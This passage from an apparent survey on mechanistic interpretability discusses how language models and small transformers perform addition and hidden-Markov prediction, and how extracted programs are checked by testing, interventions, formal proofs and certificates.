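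In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, which can involve long carries that sums of two small numbers do not. Like the small adders, the model writes the answer one digit at a time from the left. Its wrong answers are often off by one in a single digit.

Wen and colleagues explain these mistakes with a quantity they call the carry potential. It is the total of everything to the right of a column, scaled so that its whole part is the carry. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11:

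```
carry potential = 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51      carry = 1
hundreds digit  = 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6          (the sum is 651)
```

They propose that the model estimates this quantity with some random error and then rounds down. If so, it should go wrong mostly when the carry potential is close to a whole number, and this is where they found the errors. The proposal also gives another reason why 445 + 555 is hard:

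```
444 + 555:   9/10 + 9/100 +  9/1000 = 0.999      carry = 0
445 + 555:   9/10 + 9/100 + 10/1000 = 1.000      carry = 1
```

The two sums need different thousands digits, but their carry potentials differ by only 0.001. A model that estimates a running total must be precise enough to distinguish them, while the small adders, which sort each column into three exact types, must combine information from enough columns to follow the cascade. Wen and colleagues' account resembles the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku because in both, the model combines an exact calculation for one column with a rough estimate of the rest.

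The evidence for the carry potential is less direct than the ablations in the small models. It comes mainly from the last layer, where the vectors form a cluster for each output digit and vary smoothly within it as the carry potential rises. Wen and colleagues infer the model's internal carry from its mistakes, assuming the model adds each column correctly. They also trained probes to read the column sum and the carry potential, and used disagreements between the two to detect and correct wrong digits. This shows that the information for the right answer is often available when the model makes a mistake, but not that the model computes its carries from the carry potential.

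### Predicting hidden Markov sequences

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) looked for both the operands and the operation in a different numerical task, predicting the next symbol from a hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model is a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol from each one. An observer sees only the symbols.

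Suppose there are two states. State A emits a 1 with probability 0.9 and state B with probability 0.2, and after each symbol the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9. An observer who starts undecided and sees a 1 would reason as follows:

```
belief in A after seeing 1:   0.5·0.9 / (0.5·0.9 + 0.5·0.2)  = 0.82
belief in A one step later:   0.82·0.9 + 0.18·0.1            = 0.75
chance that the next is 1:    0.75·0.9 + 0.25·0.2            = 0.73
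```

Each update takes the current belief and the new symbol as operands. The operation depends on the probabilities, which a language model has to infer from the sequence.

Dai and colleagues tested 12 language models with up to 8 billion parameters on 75 such processes. Given enough symbols, the models' predictions usually approached those of an observer who knows the probabilities. None of the several known methods the researchers compared with the models matched them in every setting, but three types remained plausible. Linear n-gram methods add up a contribution from each of the last few symbols, while non-linear ones give every combination of those symbols its own weight. Spectral methods estimate matrices from counts of pairs and triples of symbols, and use these matrices to update a belief.

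They then used probes on the main directions of variation to search for each method's intermediate values in Qwen-3-1.7B, and patched the values they found. In a setting with noisy symbols and slowly changing states, the ideal observer's belief could be decoded from the first three layers, but replacing the whole vector there did not change the prediction to match, possibly because later layers still have access to the original symbols at earlier positions. The prediction based only on the last symbol was also easy to decode, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the n-gram prediction worked best. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicts less well, the ideal belief could be decoded but patching failed completely.

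Dai and colleagues conclude that the models learn an approximate n-gram method as they read. The patching results support this less strongly than they seem to, because the "belief" used for n-gram methods is the method's prediction of the next symbol, which is so close to the output that changing one easily changes the other. To study the operation, the researchers decoded the weights that a linear n-gram method would have learned by that point, but they did not patch those weights in their main experiments. The evidence that the model uses the weights is therefore weaker than the evidence about beliefs.

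The result is much clearer for a small transformer with one layer and one head, trained on a single hidden Markov process. Its attention gathered the most recent symbols, and its output weights were nearly identical to those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols.

### How much of each model this explains

The studies of addition measure success in different ways, so their results can't be ranked:

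| Model | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer adder (Quirke and colleagues) | Used only 36 nodes | More than 99.999% of sums right |
| Llama3-8B (Nikankin and colleagues) | Kept a few heads and most MLPs | 96% of the right answer's relative score, averaged over four operations |
| GPT-J (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | Kept 1% of the neurons | 80% of sums right |
| GPT-J (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | Replaced those neurons' inputs with fitted waves | About 75% of the performance with the real inputs |
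| Llama-3.1-8B (Feucht and colleagues) | Removed the 28 neurons | Accuracy fell from 95% to 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Feucht and colleagues) | Kept only those 28 in the MLP of layer 18 | Accuracy fell from 95% to 86% |

Most of these tests keep the model's own components and show where the addition takes place. Only the test with fitted waves replaces part of the computation with formulas, and it still runs the rest of GPT-J. The 86% result also depends on leaving every other layer of Llama intact. Nikankin and colleagues tested their circuit only on questions that the model answers correctly, so the 96% result is not evidence that the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes.

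None of these studies turned a language model's addition into a program that runs without the network. A program based on the circles would need the exact rule GPT-J's MLPs use to combine them. One based on heuristics would need the strength of each neuron's response as well as its label, and none of the studies tested whether the model's answers stayed the same when the neurons were replaced with their labels.

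The carry rules given earlier for the small adders are short enough to run as written. As with the sorting model, agreement on correct answers doesn't show that the two-layer model uses the full rule. The one-layer model is a harder test because it makes systematic mistakes on sums like 445 + 555.

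## Checking an extracted program

It is easy to test an extracted carry rule against the transformer it describes, but the two can agree on nearly every random sum even if the rule is wrong. There are stricter checks, up to formal proof, but a wrong program can pass each of them in a different way.

### Agreement on held-out inputs

The weakest check is to run the program and the model on inputs not used in the extraction and count how often they agree. An extracted addition program might carry a 1 only when a column's own digits sum to 10 or more. It would then give the wrong answer whenever a carry should pass through a column whose digits sum to 9.

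Of the 100 possible digit pairs, 10 sum to 9 and 45 sum to 10 or more. For two random numbers from 000 to 999, this gives:

```
carry out of the units:              0.45
carry out of the tens:               0.45 + 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.495

carry passes through the tens:       0.10 × 0.45        = 0.0450
carry passes through the hundreds:   0.10 × 0.495       = 0.0495
carry passes through both:           0.10 × 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.0045

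carry passes through at least one:   0.0450 + 0.0495 − 0.0045 = 0.09
```

A carry therefore passes through a 9 in exactly 9% of these sums (8.9% if neither number may start with a zero), and the program gets the other 91% right. Its per-digit accuracy is 97.6%, because the units and tens are always correct. If the model were a perfect adder and the test contained only three-digit sums, this program would pass the 90% threshold that Huang and colleagues use.

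The program fails on every sum with such a carry and on no others, but the average doesn't show this. Scoring the two groups separately would give 0% and 100%, but the researcher has to know which input feature to group by.

The rule for the one-layer adder uses one more column, so it fails only when a carry passes through two columns in a row that each sum to 9. That happens in 0.45% of three-digit sums, so a random test of 100 sums has a 64% chance of including no failures.

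### Errors and longer inputs

The three carry rules give different answers to 445 + 555:

| Program | Random three-digit sums right | Answer to 445 + 555 |
|---|---|---|
| Full carry rule | 100% | 1000 |
| Looks one column further | 99.55% | 0 |
| Ignores cascades | 91% | 900 |

Suppose a model follows the middle rule exactly. A perfect adder agrees with the model on 99.55% of sums but on none of the model's mistakes, so comparing them only on those mistakes exposes the difference. The comparison has to use the answers themselves. If a researcher records only whether each answer is right, two different wrong answers, such as 900 and 0, count as a match. This check also can't be used on a model that makes no mistakes.

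Longer inputs separate the rules further, because they give carries more columns to pass through:

| Digits in each number | Looks one column further | Ignores cascades |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.55% | 91.00% |
| 5 | 98.65% | 82.61% |
| 10 | 96.43% | 64.86% |
| 20 | 92.14% | 39.98% |

Even so, long random inputs can miss rare cases. A program that can pass a carry through at most four consecutive digit pairs adding up to 9 fails on about one in 15,000 random 20-digit sums. A deliberately chosen sum, such as 999999 + 1, exposes the fault. If the model fails on longer inputs, a faithful program must fail in the same way, so correct answers on those inputs would show that the program doesn't match the model.

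### Intermediate values and interventions

Comparing intermediate values can reveal a mismatch that comparing outputs misses, as it did for the compressed sorting model that Lindner and colleagues trained. But average accuracy can be misleading here too. The full carry rule and the rule that ignores cascades give the same carry out of the tens in 95.5% of three-digit sums, so a program with the wrong rule would still score 95.5% on that variable. The model may also represent the right value without using it, as the digit-extraction model does with the quotients.

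A wrong program can match a model's outputs more easily than it can predict what happens when someone changes an intermediate value. But it can still pass this second test if the map between activations and variables is too flexible, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* showed using models with random weights.

A false pass can also occur without a flexible map. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that a test of only the components named in the explanation can miss others that affect the output. They illustrate this with the function 3x + 2. Suppose one unit, p, holds x, and a later unit, q, reads p and holds 2p + 2. The output is p + q:

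```
x = 1:                         p = 1    q = 4     output 5
x = 5:                         p = 5    q = 12    output 17

x = 1, with p from x = 5:      p = 5    q = 12    output 17
x = 1, with q from x = 5:      p = 1    q = 12    output 13
```

An explanation that mentions only p passes the interchange test perfectly, because changing p also changes q. Changing q alone shows that the explanation omits part of the calculation. The remedy is to also change the components outside the explanation and check that the output stays the same.

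### Models with a known algorithm

To test whether a check catches wrong explanations, researchers need models whose algorithm they already know. They can make one by compiling a program into a transformer with Tracr. They then apply an interpretability method to the weights and compare the result with the original program. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on such models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

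The weakness of testing on compiled models is that their weights look very different from trained ones. According to Gupta and colleagues, most of the weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, and none of its features are in superposition. A method that only looked for non-zero weights could do well on Tracr models but be useless on a trained one.

Gupta and colleagues trained new transformers to follow known algorithms. During training, they swapped activations between inputs and trained each model to respond as the known program would. They also penalised any change in the output when they swapped activations outside the intended circuit. Without that penalty, the models passed the ordinary interchange test, but parts outside the circuit still affected their answers. The collection has 86 models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one based on a published circuit from a language model.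 They plotted the weights for one task, and the distribution was much closer to that of an ordinary trained model than to that of a Tracr model.

These models can reveal differences between methods that earlier tests could not. Gupta and colleagues used them to compare ACDC, which finds a circuit by intervening on connections, with subnetwork probing, which relies on gradients. ACDC was clearly better on 16 of the new models, whereas earlier comparisons, some of them on Tracr models, had found little difference.

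The new models may have an artificial feature of their own, however. Gupta and colleagues found that the models' gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the swaps worked perfectly, and this could disadvantage gradient-based methods. Zero-ablating parts outside the intended circuits also changed the output, though mean-ablating them did not. Each model performs only one small task, so a method that works well on these models may not work well on a language model.

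### The proof of the binary adder

A formal proof can cover every input, but it establishes only the statement someone chose to prove. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, to check the binary adder that MIPS extracted. They translated the Python code into Dafny by hand and added conditions that hold at each pass through the loop. Dafny then proved that the program's output always equals the sum of the two inputs.

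Michaud and colleagues' printed proof applies only to inputs of exactly ten bits and drops a carry out of the last column, though they describe the result as covering any binary numbers. There are only 1,048,576 pairs of such inputs, so a computer could test them all. A similar proof for inputs of any length would be more valuable, since testing could not replace it.

The recurrent network does not appear in the proof, which would remain valid even if the network got some sums wrong or added in a completely different way. The evidence that the program matches the network comes from the extraction and tests.

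### Compact proofs about a network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved statements about the network itself. They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer and one attention head, with no MLP or layer normalisation.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.44. If the input contains a 10 and three 9s, the 10 therefore gets about 53% of the attention. If the other three numbers are 5s, it gets 99.4%.

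Each proof has two parts. A general theorem shows that a particular calculation on the weights never gives a result above the true accuracy, for any model with this architecture. Running the calculation on a trained model then gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for that model, with all inputs equally likely. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the calculation assumes the worst case. These are the averages over the 151 models:

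| Method of proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Try inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Best method that also uses the pattern in the attention | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The second method works because attention takes a weighted average. To cover the input 7, 3, 10, 5, the method checks simpler inputs such as 7, 7, 10, 5 and 3, 3, 10, 5, which keep the same maximum and last number. If the model is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original input, which is a mixture of them.

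Proofs that require less computation have to rely more on the explanation, and their guarantees are weaker. Some of the 102 methods guarantee almost nothing, partly because small unexplained errors add up. When Gross and colleagues approximated several weight matrices separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suggest that estimates for typical cases might replace worst-case bounds, though this would give up the strict guarantee.

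Trying every input gives the best guarantee of a model's accuracy but explains nothing, so a high guaranteed accuracy is not by itself evidence for an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to score an explanation by how tight the guarantee is and how little computation it takes to prove. Gross and colleagues found some support for this. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models whose attention scores were closer to the simple pattern in the explanation. But the theorem is about accuracy and doesn't establish which steps the model follows.

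### BlockCert

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) applies certificates to pretrained language models with up to about three billion parameters. It replaces a layer of the model with an extracted version and records how closely the two agree on a set of prompts. Anyone can rerun the comparison, and digital fingerprints show whether the files have changed. A typical certificate requires the extracted layer to reproduce at least 94% of the output vectors to within 0.01.

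In all the experiments, however, the extracted layer is a copy of the original weights run by different software, with no shorter description of what the layer does. As expected, a version of TinyLlama built entirely from such copies predicted text almost exactly as well as the original on ten prompts. The certificate therefore doesn't show that an algorithm was extracted.

Andric also proved a theorem in the proof checker Lean about how errors accumulate. Let ε be the largest error that replacing a layer introduces, and let L be the most by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. For three layers, the theorem gives:

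```
total error ≤ ε₁·L₂·L₃ + ε₂·L₃ + ε₃

every ε = 0.01, every L = 2:          0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.07
every ε = 0.01, every L = 200,000:    about 400,000,000
```

The larger value of L is realistic, since the limits that Andric could calculate in five of TinyLlama's layers ranged from about 160,000 to 600,000. It gives a limit on the total error many orders of magnitude above the largest observed difference, which was about 2.13.

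The theorem also assumes that each ε holds for every input, whereas Andric measured it only on the recorded prompts. Part of the calculation of L is valid only within a small region. The theorem's conclusion therefore depends on these assumptions, and Andric does not claim a guarantee for all inputs.

### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation can pass the same checks. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, using two hidden layers of three neurons each so that it was small enough to test every circuit. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations.

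They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for each one's variables in the network. Both passed the interchange test perfectly, with 159 different placements of their variables in total.

As hidden layer size increased from two to five neurons, the median number of gate interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not make the interpretation unique.

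These counts probably overstate the problem for larger numerical tasks. XOR has only four inputs apart from noise, so many different gates can fit a neuron's values. An adder for ten-digit numbers has far more inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail. But size alone doesn't remove the ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They also argue that choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough, since one extra node is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

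In March 2026, Sun and Toneva proposed that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all such models, so their practical test creates variants of each of the two models being compared by changing parts outside its circuit. It then checks whether a model's internal vectors resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model.

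If the two models use the same algorithm, each model's variants should be closer about half the time, giving a score near 1. If a model's own variants are always closer, the score is 0. For example, the score is 0.9 if the model's own variants are closer in 110 of 200 comparisons, and 0.02 if they are closer in 198.

Besides the hand-written algorithms for detecting permutations, Sun and Toneva tested language models on identifying who received something. The average score was at least 0.73 within each model family, GPT-2 and Pythia, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier work, which found different circuits in the two families.

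The test doesn't identify the shared algorithm. It also requires a known circuit, and it assumes that linear maps between internal vectors capture the differences that matter. One could compile an extracted program into a transformer and compare the result with the original model, but a difference in how the two encode numbers might look like a difference in algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts and controls the model's behaviour. Physicists similarly accept both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities but make the same predictions. In the XOR network, all 159 placements correctly predict the results of the tested swaps, so any of them could be used to control the output through such swaps.

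This reply works only when the competing descriptions give the same results for the intended use. For example, either of the two programs for the spring can predict its motion, but a researcher who wants to edit an earlier position needs to know which one describes the model.
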